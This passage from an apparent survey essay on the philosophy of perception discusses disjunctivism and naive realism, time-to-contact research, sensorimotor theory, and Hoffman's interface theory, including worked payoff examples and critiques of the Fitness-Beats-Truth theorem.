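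Crispin Wright objects that disjunctivism doesn't help against a sceptic. The sceptic can grant that you may be in touch with a real lemon and still ask what entitles you to believe it, when you can't tell whether you are seeing a lemon or only seem to be. McDowell accepts that disjunctivism doesn't prove that we aren't being deceived. It only removes one route to scepticism, the step from "I couldn't tell the difference" to "my evidence is the same." That is a gain, but a person could also block that step without disjunctivism. Timothy Williamson, for example, treats seeing that there is a lemon as a way of knowing that there is one. Someone who is hallucinating doesn't know in this way, though the appearance can be the same in both cases.

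### Screening off

Howard Robinson tried to support the common-kind premise with an argument about causes. Suppose a scientist puts someone's brain into exactly the state it is in when the person sees a lemon, but with no lemon present. The same immediate cause should have the same effect, so the experience should be of the same kind. Naive realists answer that the lemon is a constituent of seeing as well as a cause of it, so the brain state alone is not enough. Similarly, two batters can swing in exactly the same way but only one may get a hit, because a hit requires a ball as well as a swing.

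Martin pointed out that the argument is more dangerous in reverse, when it starts from the hallucination. The hallucination needs only the brain state, and the brain is also in that state when a person really sees a lemon. The person who sees must therefore also have whatever kind of experience the hallucinator has. That experience is enough to explain why it seems to the hallucinator that a lemon is there, so it should be enough to explain why it seems that way to the person who sees, without mentioning the real lemon. Philosophers say that the shared experience "screens off" the lemon. This objection allows that the lemon is part of seeing but threatens to make that fact irrelevant to what seeing is like.

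Martin replies that a hallucination with the same brain cause has no positive character of its own. It is an event that the person cannot tell, by introspection, from seeing a lemon. Seeing a lemon also has this property, since nobody can tell it from itself. But the property depends on seeing to explain anything. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote buys groceries because shopkeepers can't tell it from a genuine note, and this works only because they accept genuine notes. Genuine notes also look genuine, but that doesn't make their being genuine irrelevant to why shops accept banknotes.

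The reply is coherent, but many philosophers cannot believe that there is nothing more to say about a hallucinator's experience of vivid yellow. Susanna Siegel objects that a dog can presumably hallucinate, although it cannot introspect and so cannot try to tell its experiences apart. According to *The "screening-off" argument for epistemic disjunctivism*, Martin went further than he needed to because he wrongly assumed that only one kind of inner state can underlie a mental property involving the surroundings. If several kinds can, hallucinations that match seeing could have positive natures of their own, and of more than one kind.

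Intentionalists avoid the problem by accepting the common-kind premise. They give up the claim that the lemon is a constituent of the experience, but they can still say that the person sees the lemon and not an inner picture of it. This is enough for anyone who wants only to deny that we perceive the world by way of inner pictures.

### Does vision science refute naive realism?

Some critics argue that we perceive only the last link in the causal chain from the lemon to the experience. Direct realists reply that we see the lemon itself by means of that chain. John Campbell, another naive realist, compares this to seeing a tree through a window without seeing a picture of it on the pane. Yet glass does nothing, while the brain does a great deal, so a television may seem a better comparison. Campbell therefore imagines a medium that can be transparent like glass, but stays transparent only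 by constantly adjusting to the finest details of the scene. Even if the adjustment were very complicated, we would still see the scene.

French and Phillips use this comparison to answer the charge that naive realism conflicts with science, made most forcefully by Tyler Burge, a philosopher who has written at length about vision science. He argues that vision scientists explain perceptual states by sensory signals and the state of the perceiver. These can be the same whether a person sees a lemon or hallucinates one, so vision scientists class both states as the same kind. They also describe these states as representations that the visual system infers from its signals.

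French and Phillips accept all of this as an account of the processing that makes seeing possible, but they deny that the products of that processing are the conscious experience of seeing. A lump of clay may make up a statue, but the two differ because the lump would survive being squashed and the statue would not. Likewise, the brain could represent a lemon when there is no lemon, but a person could not see a lemon that wasn't there. On their account, a psychologist who explains perception with Bayes' rule can also be a naive realist.

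French and Phillips apply the same distinction to particular experiments. In one study, surrounding circles made a disc look bigger or smaller than it was, yet people opened their fingers to about the right width when they reached for it. The philosopher Bence Nanay takes this to show that the brain represents two sizes at once, which would be hard to explain if perception were just a relation to the disc. French and Phillips reply that there may well be two representations, only one of which contributes to conscious seeing. They add that other researchers dispute the finding.

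Their argument succeeds as a defence, because no experiment on signals and processing can show, without a further philosophical assumption, that the lemon is not part of the experience. But the same distinction also prevents the experiments from supporting naive realism, so the case for it still rests on how experience seems. Ernst and Banks's predictions about the ridge, for example, would have been the same if naive realism were false.

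### The star that no longer exists

A star can explode long before its light reaches us, which is a special problem for naive realists. Moran, in *Naïve Realism, Seeing Stars, and Perceiving the Past*, presents the problem as a conflict between three claims that each seem true: you see the star, the star no longer exists, and nobody can see what no longer exists. Intentionalists and sense-data theorists can give up the third claim, because they think that seeing a star is having an experience that the star caused, and a cause can be gone by the time its effect occurs. But naive realists think that the star is part of the experience, and something that doesn't exist cannot be part of something that does.

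Naive realists might say that when we look at a star that no longer exists, we directly see its light, which still does. Moran objects that this won't work for every case. If something destroyed the flowers on a desk in the instant that their light takes to reach you, no visible patch of light would remain for you to see in their place. Naive realists might say instead that you only seem to see the star, as in a hallucination. But nothing has gone wrong with your eyes or brain, and all seeing involves some delay, so if a delay meant that we didn't see the star, we would never see anything. Even light from a lemon a metre away takes about three billionths of a second to arrive, and the nervous system then takes much longer to respond.

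Moran concludes that naive realists must adopt eternalism, the view that past things exist just as much as present ones, only at a different time. On this view, you see an earlier stage of the star, which exists in the past just as Paris exists elsewhere. Naive realists must then reject presentism, the common-sense view that only the present exists, which is odd for a theory whose main appeal is to common sense.

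da Silva (2026), in *Spacetime and perception*, offers a reply that draws on special relativity. Observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which distant events are happening now, but they all agree about which events could have sent light to a given place and moment. da Silva proposes that an object can be part of an experience if its visible properties belong to that set, which physicists call the past light cone. The star qualifies for every observer, whether or not it "still" exists. Relativity already gives philosophers a strong reason to doubt that the universe has a single present, so the price that Moran names may not be very high.

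### Gibson and the structure of light

Naive realists can leave it to psychologists to discover how the brain makes seeing possible. Gibson thought psychologists had misdescribed the brain's task by starting with a still image on the retina and asking how the brain could recover a world from it. He started instead with the light that fills a room. Light reflected from the surrounding surfaces reaches every point in the room from all directions, and it varies with direction according to what those surfaces are like. An animal moving through the room samples this light from a continuous series of points, and the pattern changes in regular ways. When a person walks forwards, for instance, the things in view spread outwards from the point the person is heading for.

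*A Primer on Gibsonian Information* (Alicea, Cialfi and colleagues, 2024) explains that Gibson described what we perceive in terms of "higher-order" variables, which are patterns across space and time. The brightness of a single point reveals very little, but a pattern may occur only when a certain fact about the surroundings holds. Gibson said that such a pattern "specifies" the fact. Some of the facts that matter most to an animal are what he called affordances, the actions that its surroundings make possible, such as grasping a lemon or climbing a step.

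On flat ground, for example, an observer can judge an object's height from the horizon, which crosses everything at the level of the observer's eyes. If your eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground and the horizon crosses a tree a quarter of the way up, the tree is 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 metres tall. The size of the tree's image alone doesn't determine its height, because the image shrinks with distance, but the horizon crosses the tree at the same point however far away it is.

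An agent can also use such patterns to act without working out where things are. Alicea and colleagues mention the baseball fielder who has to catch a high ball. On one account, fielders run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line against the background. This brings them to the right place without their having to predict where the ball will land from its speed and direction.

### Time to contact

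The psychologist David Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers use a pattern of this kind to brake. It is the quantity that gannets might use in diving, the angular width of an image divided by the rate at which it grows, and researchers call it tau. Suppose that the image of an approaching object is 0.10 radians wide and is growing by 0.05 radians per second. Then

tau = 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 seconds,

and the object will arrive in about 2 seconds if it comes straight at the eye at a constant speed. It could be a lemon 7 cm wide, 70 cm away and rolling at 35 cm per second, or a car 2 metres wide, 20 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second. The two produce the same width and the same rate of growth, and in both cases the observer has 2 seconds to move aside.

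Tau could also tell a driver how hard to brake. If a car slows at a steady rate a and will stop exactly at an obstacle, its distance is v²/2a. Dividing this by the speed v gives

tau = v / 2a.

Tau is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed of approach. If a driver brakes at the constant rate that would stop the car just at the obstacle, tau falls by half a second every second. For example, a driver 20 metres from a wall at 10 metres per second needs to slow by 2.5 metres per second each second. After one second the speed is 7.5 metres per second and the distance is 11.25 metres, so tau has fallen from 2 seconds to 1.5. If tau falls by more than half a second each second, the driver has to brake harder, and can tell this without knowing the distance or the speed.

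The evidence on whether people use tau is mixed. In 1991 Savelsbergh, Whiting and Bootsma had people catch a ball that shrank as it approached. Its image grew more slowly than an ordinary ball's would, so tau indicated a later arrival, and the catchers closed their hands later. But John Wann pointed out in 1996 that the delay was much smaller than it would have been if they had relied on tau alone.

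Patricia DeLucia reported a different kind of failure in 1991. Observers watching two approaching objects on a screen tended to judge that a large, distant one would reach them before a small, near one, even when the small one would arrive first. Tau does not depend on size, so people who used only tau would not make this error. In later experiments, the error disappeared when observers were familiar with the objects' sizes. Helmholtz and Gregory would expect this, because familiar size is knowledge the perceiver brings to the scene.

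Lorv (2011), in *Time-to-collision of looming spherical objects*, reports that many studies support the claim that people use time to contact, but that the evidence for tau itself is inconclusive. Lee later extended his theory to movements in general. He proposed that people guide a movement by keeping the tau of one closing gap, such as that between hand and ball, in a fixed ratio to the tau of another. Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets (2003) argue that experimental results can agree with this theory without supporting it. One reason for caution is that two gaps that close smoothly at the same moment will often have taus in a nearly fixed ratio towards the end, whatever guides the hand.

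People probably combine tau with other sources of information, such as size and the differences between their two eyes' images. This is less than Gibson's followers hoped for, but it still counts against the assumption that a perceiver must always work out distance and speed before acting.

### Does using a pattern require inference?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection to Gibson would apply even if people used tau all the time. Tau is a property of the light, not of the car. It may be a reliable sign that the car will arrive in 2 seconds, but a perceiver who detects tau still has to get from the sign to perceiving when the car will arrive, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that only inference could do this. Saying that the perceiver "picks up" the information doesn't explain how this happens.

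Gibson's followers answer that an animal can be suited to a regularity without representing it. A gannet that folds its wings whenever tau falls below a certain value needs no premise about how images grow, just as a thermostat works without a theory of heat. This answer is convincing for simple, urgent actions, less so when tau is misleading, as it is for a bird that speeds up as it dives, and least so for recognizing things. Nobody has found a pattern in the light that only edible lemons produce, since a good plaster lemon in the right light would produce the same one. A perceiver can tell the two apart by touching, smelling or cutting them, but someone who takes something for a lemon at a glance relies on the fact that most things that look like lemons are lemons.

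### Seeing as skilled exploration

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë developed Gibson's emphasis on movement into a theory of seeing. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they argued that to see is to explore the surroundings with a practical grasp of how one's movements change the sensory signals. The image of a lemon on your retina grows as you move towards it, shifts when you look down, and disappears when you shut your eyes. Shutting your eyes doesn't affect sounds, but turning your head changes how they reach each ear. O'Regan and Noë thought that these differences explain why seeing is unlike hearing, even though the nerves for both carry the same kind of pulses. Müller had attributed the contrast to the nerves or the brain.

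They also held that the world serves as an external memory that the eyes can consult at any time. You have the impression of seeing a whole room in detail, but your brain needn't store the detail, because you can get any of it by looking. People do sometimes miss large changes in a scene while believing that they see all of it, as we would expect if this view is right.

They drew further support from a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita built for blind people around 1970, in which a camera controlled a grid of vibrating points on the skin. Users who moved the camera themselves came to perceive objects in front of them instead of a tickle on the back. This suggests that perception depends on what a person can do with a signal as well as on which nerve carries it.

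A common objection is that people have vivid visual experiences in dreams, when they aren't exploring anything. O'Regan and Noë can reply that experience depends on having the skill, not on using it at that moment. But a dreamer has no lemon to look at, so the brain must be able to supply at least some of the detail itself. Someone who knows how a lemon's image would change with each movement also has something very like a world-model. Anil Seth has proposed that a predictive brain could store such knowledge in its generative model. The theory is therefore a better argument against a detailed inner picture than against inner models in general.

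### Illusion and limited range

All direct realists accept that things can look different from how they are. Gibson blamed many illusions on laboratories where people had to keep still and look at simplified displays through one eye. Moving freely does help people detect many illusions, but not all of them, since Gregory's mask deceives people even when they look at it with both eyes. Naive realists hold that a person experiencing an illusion is still in contact with a real object, and they need not claim that this contact always leads to true beliefs.

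Defenders of this view concede that we perceive very little of what is there. Campbell describes seeing as a relation between a person, an object and a standpoint, because people always see an object from somewhere and never see all of it at once. A person who sees a lemon misses its far side, its temperature and any light it reflects outside the visible range. This doesn't imply that the person sees something other than the lemon, just as a visitor who has seen only one street of Lisbon has still seen Lisbon itself rather than a picture of it.

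Naive realists explain what it is like to see a lemon partly by the lemon's own colour, so, as Moran stresses, they have to hold that colours and other such qualities are in the world and not in the mind. Critics object that physics describes only fields and forces, which have nothing in them like the yellow we see. French and Phillips reply that physics may describe the most fundamental level of reality, while lemons and their colours exist at a less fundamental one. This reply works fairly well for lemons, because few people think that a thing is unreal just because it is made of smaller things. It is less convincing for colour, since the critics doubt that anything at any level has the quality we seem to see. If they are right, naive realism fails for colour, even if we still see lemons themselves and not mental stand-ins for them.

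## The view that evolution hides reality from us, and the tests of it

Critics of naive realism doubt that anything in the world is like the yellow we see in a lemon. Hoffman extends this doubt to the lemon's shape, its position on the table and even the space around it. His reason is that natural selection preserves percepts that help animals survive and reproduce, and he argues that such percepts would almost never be accurate.

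Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file itself isn't blue, rectangular or in the corner of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages, which would only distract someone who wants to write a letter. In Hoffman's interface theory, space is our desktop and physical objects are its icons. He and the mathematician Chetan Prakash write in *Objects of consciousness* that something in the world triggers the experience of a lion, but that it almost surely doesn't resemble a lion. *Interfacing consciousness*, a more recent statement of the theory, puts the probability that an apple we see is there, however we observe it, at "almost certainly zero". Helmholtz also denied that sensations resemble their causes, but he thought that regularities among sensations reveal regularities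 in the world, which Hoffman denies.

An obvious objection to Hoffman's view is that a snake couldn't hurt us if it were only an icon. Hoffman answers that we must take icons seriously but not literally. Dragging a file's blue icon to the bin can destroy a day's work, although the file itself was never blue. He is right that the snake's bite shows only that the percept was a good guide to action. But one critic of his work with Prakash objected that perceiving the truth serves fitness when a tiger charges at you. Hoffman therefore has to show that accurate perception usually does not serve fitness.

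### Games in which accurate percepts lose

Hoffman and his co-workers used evolutionary games to try to show that evolution hides reality from us. Simulated players look at territories that hold different amounts of a resource, choose one and collect its payoff. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit their way of perceiving. Hoffman counts a set of percepts as veridical if it preserves relations in the world, such as the order of the amounts. For example, if red stands for less and green for more, every amount that looks red must be smaller than every amount that looks green.

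If more of a resource is always better, percepts that track the payoff also track the amount. But an animal with too little water dies of thirst and one with too much drowns, and the same holds for salt, warmth and much else that a body has to keep steady. Suppose that a patch of ground holds from 1 to 6 units of salt, all equally likely, with these payoffs:

| Units of salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
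|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

An animal with only two percepts comes across two random patches and takes the better-looking one, or either if they look the same. If its percepts are "low" (1 to 3) and "high" (4 to 6), they are useless for this choice, because low and high patches both pay 3.33 on average. If its percepts are "good" (3 or 4) and "poor" (the rest), a good patch pays 6 and a poor one pays 2 on average. At least one of the two patches is good with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so the animal earns

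5/9 × 6 + 4/9 × 2 = 4.22.

"Low" and "high" preserve the order of the amounts, while "poor" covers both the smallest and largest amounts. If animals leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, those with the "good/poor" percepts could grow from 1 percent of the population to a majority in 20 generations.

Justin Mark, who worked with Hoffman, simulated the evolution of percepts of this kind from random starting points. Simulated robots gathered drink cans from squares that each held 0 to 10, and they scored highest for a square with 5. Each robot saw every square as either red or green. After 500 generations, the successful robots saw one colour for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other colour for 2 to 8.

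Hoffman also cites real animals, such as male jewel beetles that have tried to mate with beer bottles as brown, glossy and dimpled as a female's wing cases. This shows that the beetles rely on a shortcut that fails in new surroundings. But in their old surroundings, a brown, dimpled shine did indicate a female, so seeing it gave the beetles true information about where females were.

The accurate percepts lose in the salt example only because the animal has so few. With six percepts, one for each amount, it would earn 4.44, more than with "good" and "poor". In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) worked through every case of a similar but smaller problem. Their world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which an agent can group in 15 ways. If the task is to name the first digit, an agent that only separates 00 and 01 from 10 and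 11 has one bit of information and is always right. An agent that merges 00 with 10 but recognizes the other two states has 1.5 bits on average, yet it can be right only three times in four. The agent's success depends on which distinctions it makes. But adding distinctions while keeping all the existing ones never lowers an agent's best possible score, as long as the extra distinctions carry no penalty.

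A living brain needs time and energy to make distinctions. Hoffman's games therefore support the modest conclusion that an animal with few percepts and one fixed need should use those percepts to register differences that affect its payoff.

### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, offers a more general argument. It compares two strategies for choosing among territories. With either strategy, an animal receives the same sensory states and uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(w | x), the probability of each state of the world w given the sensory state x. Each state of the world also has a fitness value f(w), which the animal knows.

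The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world for each territory and chooses the territory whose most probable state has the highest fitness. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages over all the possible states,

F(x) = Σ f(w) × P(w | x),

and chooses the territory with the highest average.

In their example there are three foods, with fitness values of 20, 4 and 3. The best food is rare, with a prior probability of 1/7, and the other two have 3/7 each. The animal must choose between an item that produces sensory state x₁ and one that produces x₂. The first food produces x₁ a quarter of the time, the second three quarters and the third a quarter, and otherwise they produce x₂. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

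| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After x₁ | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| After x₂ | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

Truth takes x₁ to be the food worth 4 and x₂ to be the food worth 3, so it chooses x₁ and gets 5 on average. Fitness-only chooses x₂ and gets 6.6 on average, because it takes into account the one-in-five chance that x₂ is the excellent food.

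Fitness-only can never have a lower expected payoff from its first choice, since it chooses the highest average by definition. If the two strategies prefer different territories, it will normally earn more than Truth against either kind of opponent, and in a very large population it will drive Truth to extinction. If they prefer the same territory, each gets it half the time, and Fitness-only may lose its advantage. The proof therefore depends on how often the two agree. For n possible sensory states, Prakash and colleagues count n ways of agreeing and divide by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing territories. This gives a probability of agreement of 2/(n − 1), so that Fitness-only dominates with a probability of at least

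1 − 2/(n − 1) = (n − 3)/(n − 1).

The bound is 50 percent for 5 sensory states and 98 percent for 101.

The counting step is faulty because the n(n − 1)/2 pairings include only pairs of different territories, which leaves out the cases in which the strategies agree. With two sensory states, the formula gives an impossible probability of 2. If the two choices were independent and every territory were equally likely, the probability of agreement would be 1/n, and the bound would hold easily. But the choices aren't independent, because both strategies use the same fitness values and probabilities.

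The theorem also covers all possible fitness functions, including ones that jump wildly from one state to the next. If fitness changes smoothly and each sensory state covers a narrow range of the world, the most probable state has nearly the average fitness for that range, and Truth loses almost nothing. The theorem bounds how often Fitness-only is ahead, but not by how much. Prakash and colleagues similarly point out that functions with a peak or a dip vastly outnumber those that only rise or only fall, but we can't tell from that count which functions animals face.

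Even a sound proof would not show that percepts hide the world. The two strategies have the same percepts and differ only in how they choose. Fitness-only uses the probability of every state of the world, while Truth uses only its best guess. Doctors reason like Fitness-only when they test a mole that is probably harmless, because the small chance of cancer matters more than the most likely diagnosis. Anyone who thinks that perception is inference can accept this. Prakash and colleagues conclude instead that perceptual inference takes place among an animal's own representations and not over states of the world. But their theorem can't support this, because both of its strategies assign probabilities to states of the world.

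*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, since it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. Hoffman's group has since published further theorems, in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, on whether percepts preserve structures in the world. The paper concludes that they don't, even within the narrow range our senses cover, unless the payoff functions are strongly restricted. That again leaves open which payoff functions occur in nature.

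### Many goals and one set of percepts

Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing needs, because Fitness-only does at least as well as Truth at every moment. But Fitness-only can adapt to a new need only because it keeps the probabilities of the states of the world and can combine them with new payoffs. An animal that perceived only "good" and "poor" could not adapt in this way.

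Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) based the main test of interface theory on this in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If very fresh and very salty water look the same to the frog, it can still lay its eggs in the right place. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, the same percepts will lead it to search very salty pools for food.

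The frog could avoid the problem if pools looked different to it whenever its goal changed. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception doesn't work this way. An apple looks the same whether you want to eat it or throw it, and the equal lines in an illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. In one well-known experiment, hills seemed to look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when other researchers gave the wearers a different explanation for the backpack. Psychologists still disagree about whether goals can alter percepts, so Berke and colleagues conclude only that animals with many goals need accurate percepts if those percepts stay the same when goals change.

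The salt example shows why. Suppose the animal has two more goals, one whose payoff is the number of units and one whose payoff is 7 minus that number. It always knows its current goal and chooses the patch whose percept has the higher average payoff for that goal. When more salt is better, "high" patches yield 5 on average and "low" ones 2. At least one of two patches is high with probability 3/4, so the animal's average payoff is 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 2 = 4.25. The average is the same when less salt is better. For either new goal, "good" and "poor" patches both yield 3.50 on average, so these percepts no longer help the animal choose.

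| Goal | "Low/high" | "Good/poor" |
|---|---|---|
| A middling amount | 3.33 | 4.22 |
| As much as possible | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| As little as possible | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| Total | 11.83 | 11.22 |

Accurate percepts now earn the most. Of the 31 ways to sort six amounts into two percepts, the best two for these three goals separate either 1 and 2 or 5 and 6 from the rest. Each earns 12.11 in total and preserves the order of the amounts.

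The two added goals make this result easy to get, because their payoffs only rise or only fall. Berke and colleagues excluded all such payoffs from their simulations. They used 11 amounts of a resource and two percepts, red and green, as Mark had done, and Hoffman's group gave them the details of the original work. Each run began with 1,000 agents with random percepts. In each of 100 rounds, the agents chose among 2 to 11 amounts. An agent knew the payoff function for that round, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and chose an item of that colour. It could adapt its choices to the goal but could not change its percepts. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colour assignments had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching.

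Berke and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times for each of several numbers of goals, with 1,500 generations per run. With one goal, veridical percepts became the most common kind in only 8 percent of runs, much as Hoffman would expect. That rose to 12 percent with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. By the end of the runs with 2,000 goals, 82 percent of all agents split the amounts almost evenly, seeing the lowest five or six as one colour and the rest as the other. This happened even though about 99 percent of the possible sets of percepts, and so nearly all of those at the start, were not veridical.

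The two hundred goals were less varied than their number suggests, because their random payoff functions were often similar. In further runs, Berke and colleagues used just two goals and varied how much their payoff functions overlapped. Veridical percepts won in 10 percent of runs when the overlap was almost complete, in 91 percent when it was about half, and in every run when it was about a tenth.

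Accurate percepts do well here because neighbouring amounts usually have similar payoffs, whatever the goal, so an agent loses little by grouping them together. If payoffs varied at random from one amount to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect selection across many goals to favour no set of percepts over another. They add that animals would then have no reason to perceive the amount at all.

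The perception that evolved is only crudely accurate, since an agent that sees only red and green learns very little about an amount. The simulations also cover only one quantity. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than goals could devote one dimension to each goal, and its percepts could then fit Hoffman's description.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash had similarly suggested in 2015 that an animal might sort its tasks into groups and evolve a separate representation for each group. The disputed experiment in which people misjudged a disc's size but reached for it with the right grip would be an example. But separate representations take extra resources, and each would still have to serve every task in its group. An object's position matters for reaching it, throwing something at it, hiding behind it and running away from it, so Berke's argument applies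 especially strongly to the spatial properties that Hoffman considers mere icons. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) similarly argues that vision requires accurate internal models, so that "fitness needs truth", though it allows that shortcuts are enough for some tasks.

The dispute has continued in simulations. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues first set out to repeat some of the early games, but found no software that would let them do so exactly. Berke's group published its code and data, which Mattes reused in 2026.

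### Are percepts that track payoffs accurate?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that the winners in Hoffman's games also perceive accurately, because they represent payoffs accurately. A contributor to Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, makes the same point. On this reading, the games show only that accurate perception of payoffs beats accurate perception of resources when the games are designed so that payoffs don't correspond to resources.

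Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that payoffs are not features of the world in itself. Dung is valuable to a hungry fly but not to a hungry person, and the payoff to the fly would disappear if the fly did. They add that a brown, glossy bottle looks to us like an object, not a payoff, and that it seems it would still be brown and glossy if nobody were there, which they think is false.

Payoffs depend on the animal, but facts about how a thing relates to an animal are still facts. An adult can climb a step that is too high for a toddler, and an adult who sees the step as climbable is right about it. Gibson's affordances are facts of this kind.

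Hoffman's group also claims that selection pushes percepts towards carrying no information about the state of the world. This cannot be right for the games, because if a payoff depends only on the amount of salt, a percept carries at least as much information about the amount as about the payoff. The "good/poor" percepts carry 0.92 bits about the amount, compared with 1 bit for "low/high".

Cohen also argues that nobody can call a percept false without first saying what it represents. Hoffman and his colleagues answer that engineers can measure how much information a signal carries without knowing what it means. But a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high carries as much information as a correct one, so measuring information can't separate truth from error. Cohen is right that Hoffman needs an account of what percepts represent. The psychologist Shimon Edelman offers one possible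 account in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots* (2014), arguing that selection favours percepts that correctly represent the relations between things.

### Too much salt or too little

The psychologist Barton Anderson thinks that the games are a special case, because the players only choose between territories and never have to correct anything. A cook who doesn't like how a soup tastes needs to know whether it has too much salt or too little. If both tasted the same, the cook would know that something was wrong but not how to fix it. Anderson concludes that when the payoff peaks at a middle amount, animals have a reason to perceive the amount itself, and that how much they like it should follow the payoff.

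Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that an animal can try something and notice whether things improve. They also point to megapodes, birds that don't have to learn their percepts and can look after themselves from the day they hatch. They argue that the value of a food depends on so many vitamins, minerals and other substances that no animal could track them all.

Trial and error works, but it is slower, and it requires percepts that show whether things have improved. In the salt example, an animal that reduces the amount from 6 units to 5 triples its payoff but still perceives "poor". With more percepts it could notice the improvement, but it would still first try the wrong direction about half the time. The megapodes show that percepts can be inborn, but not that a chick perceives too hot and too cold as the same. The point about food is better, because people can enjoy an orange without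 perceiving how much vitamin C it contains. For some quantities, then, an overall impression of value may be all that an animal has.

Anderson's cook is another example of Berke's argument, because the cook has to use the same taste for two different tasks, adding salt and diluting the soup.

### Does the argument undercut itself?

Evolutionary biologists describe organisms that compete for food in space and pass on genes over time. If Hoffman is right, organisms, food, genes and space are all icons, and so are the fossils and DNA sequences that biologists use as evidence for evolution. His conclusion therefore seems to undermine the evidence for his premise. Bagwell (2023) argues in *Debunking interface theory* that this makes Hoffman's case self-defeating. Allan (2022) makes a similar objection in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism* and adds that Hoffman oversimplifies evolutionary theory.

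In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, the psychologist John Hummel also accuses Hoffman of contradicting himself. He says the theory leads to solipsism, the view that one can know only that one's own mind exists. The charge of solipsism is less convincing, since Hoffman holds that something outside us triggers our percepts. Hoffman also proposes that this outside world consists of conscious agents, but the evolutionary games don't support this.

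Hoffman answers the charge of self-defeat with Universal Darwinism, the principle that whenever things copy themselves with variations, the variants that copy themselves best will spread. The principle doesn't mention DNA, animals or space, so it could hold in a world without them. *Fusions of Consciousness*, which defends the theory, raises the problem from physics. It takes quantum theory and gravity to show that space and time are not fundamental, and asks how this can fit with evolution, which describes organisms in space and time. It answers that the mathematics of evolution itself refutes the assumption that accurate perception makes animals fitter.

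Bagwell argues that the appeal to Universal Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma. The principle does seem too weak for Hoffman's purpose. It doesn't imply that anything copies itself, that our percepts arose in this way, or that payoffs usually peak in the middle. Hoffman relies for all of this on facts from ordinary biology, such as the body's need for a steady level of salt. He could do without these facts by considering all possible payoff functions, as the theorem does, but then his conclusion would again depend on functions that may never occur.

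A defender might instead treat the argument as a reduction to absurdity. The defender would assume that biologists are right about organisms and space, show that organisms would then have unreliable percepts, and conclude that the ordinary view undermines itself. This is a legitimate argument, but it shows only that one of the assumptions is wrong. The step from evolution to unreliable percepts depends on the games and the theorem, and it is much easier to give up than the existence of organisms.

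### What would settle the dispute

Experiments could show whether selection has favoured accurate percepts of a given quantity in a given species. A researcher could choose a quantity for which a middle value is best, such as temperature, and find a low value and a high value that are equally bad for the animal. If untrained animals respond differently to the middle value but always respond to the two extremes alike, their percepts probably track fitness rather than temperature, as Hoffman proposes. If they seek warmth at one extreme and avoid it at the other, their percepts preserve the order of the temperatures. The researcher must not reward the animals for telling the extremes apart, because that would give them a new goal.

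Berke and colleagues would expect the result to depend on how many uses the species has for the quantity. They suggest that interface theory might be true of a dung beetle, which may have only one use for its ball of dung. People have many uses for warmth and can easily tell a bath that is too cold from one that is too hot.

Better simulations would also help. Researchers could measure the payoffs that real animals face, account realistically for the resources each percept uses, and let simulated agents evolve either one set of percepts for all goals or a separate set for each. If evolution favored separate sets tuned to payoffs, Hoffman would have an answer to Berke. The resources must be realistic because Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues found that changing the resources required or the tasks can reverse which of two representations does better.

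None of this would test Hoffman's claim that space and objects are themselves icons. Anderson points out that many sensations grow steadily with measured physical quantities, as brightness does with the intensity of light. Hoffman and his colleagues reply that physical measurements also belong to the interface, so the match is between two parts of the interface. On that view, no comparison of a percept with a measurement could be evidence against the theory. But the evolutionary games can't support it either, because they compare percepts with amounts of a resource that the programmer treats as real.

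Hoffman offers one prediction, that no physical object has a definite position or spin when nobody observes it, and he cites experiments in quantum physics as confirmation. But quantum mechanics predicts the same results without any premise about the evolution of perception. The physicist David Bohm devised a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions, and it predicts these results too. The experiments therefore can't show whether Hoffman is right or whether we perceive real objects in real space.

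## The view that we know only the structure of the world

The structure view holds that we can know the relations between things in the world but not the things themselves. It lies between Hoffman's view, that our percepts don't preserve even those relations, and direct realism, which holds that we are in contact with the things themselves. On the structure view, someone who sees a lemon beside a lime can infer that the fruits differ in some way that affects the light, but not that either has anything like the yellow or green of the percept.

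### Kant's things in themselves

Immanuel Kant set the best-known limit of this kind in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He held that we know appearances, which are objects as they appear to beings with our kind of senses, and can know nothing about things in themselves. In his view, even space and time belong to our way of perceiving. Kant was stricter than the later structure view because he did not think the spatial relations we see hold between things in themselves.

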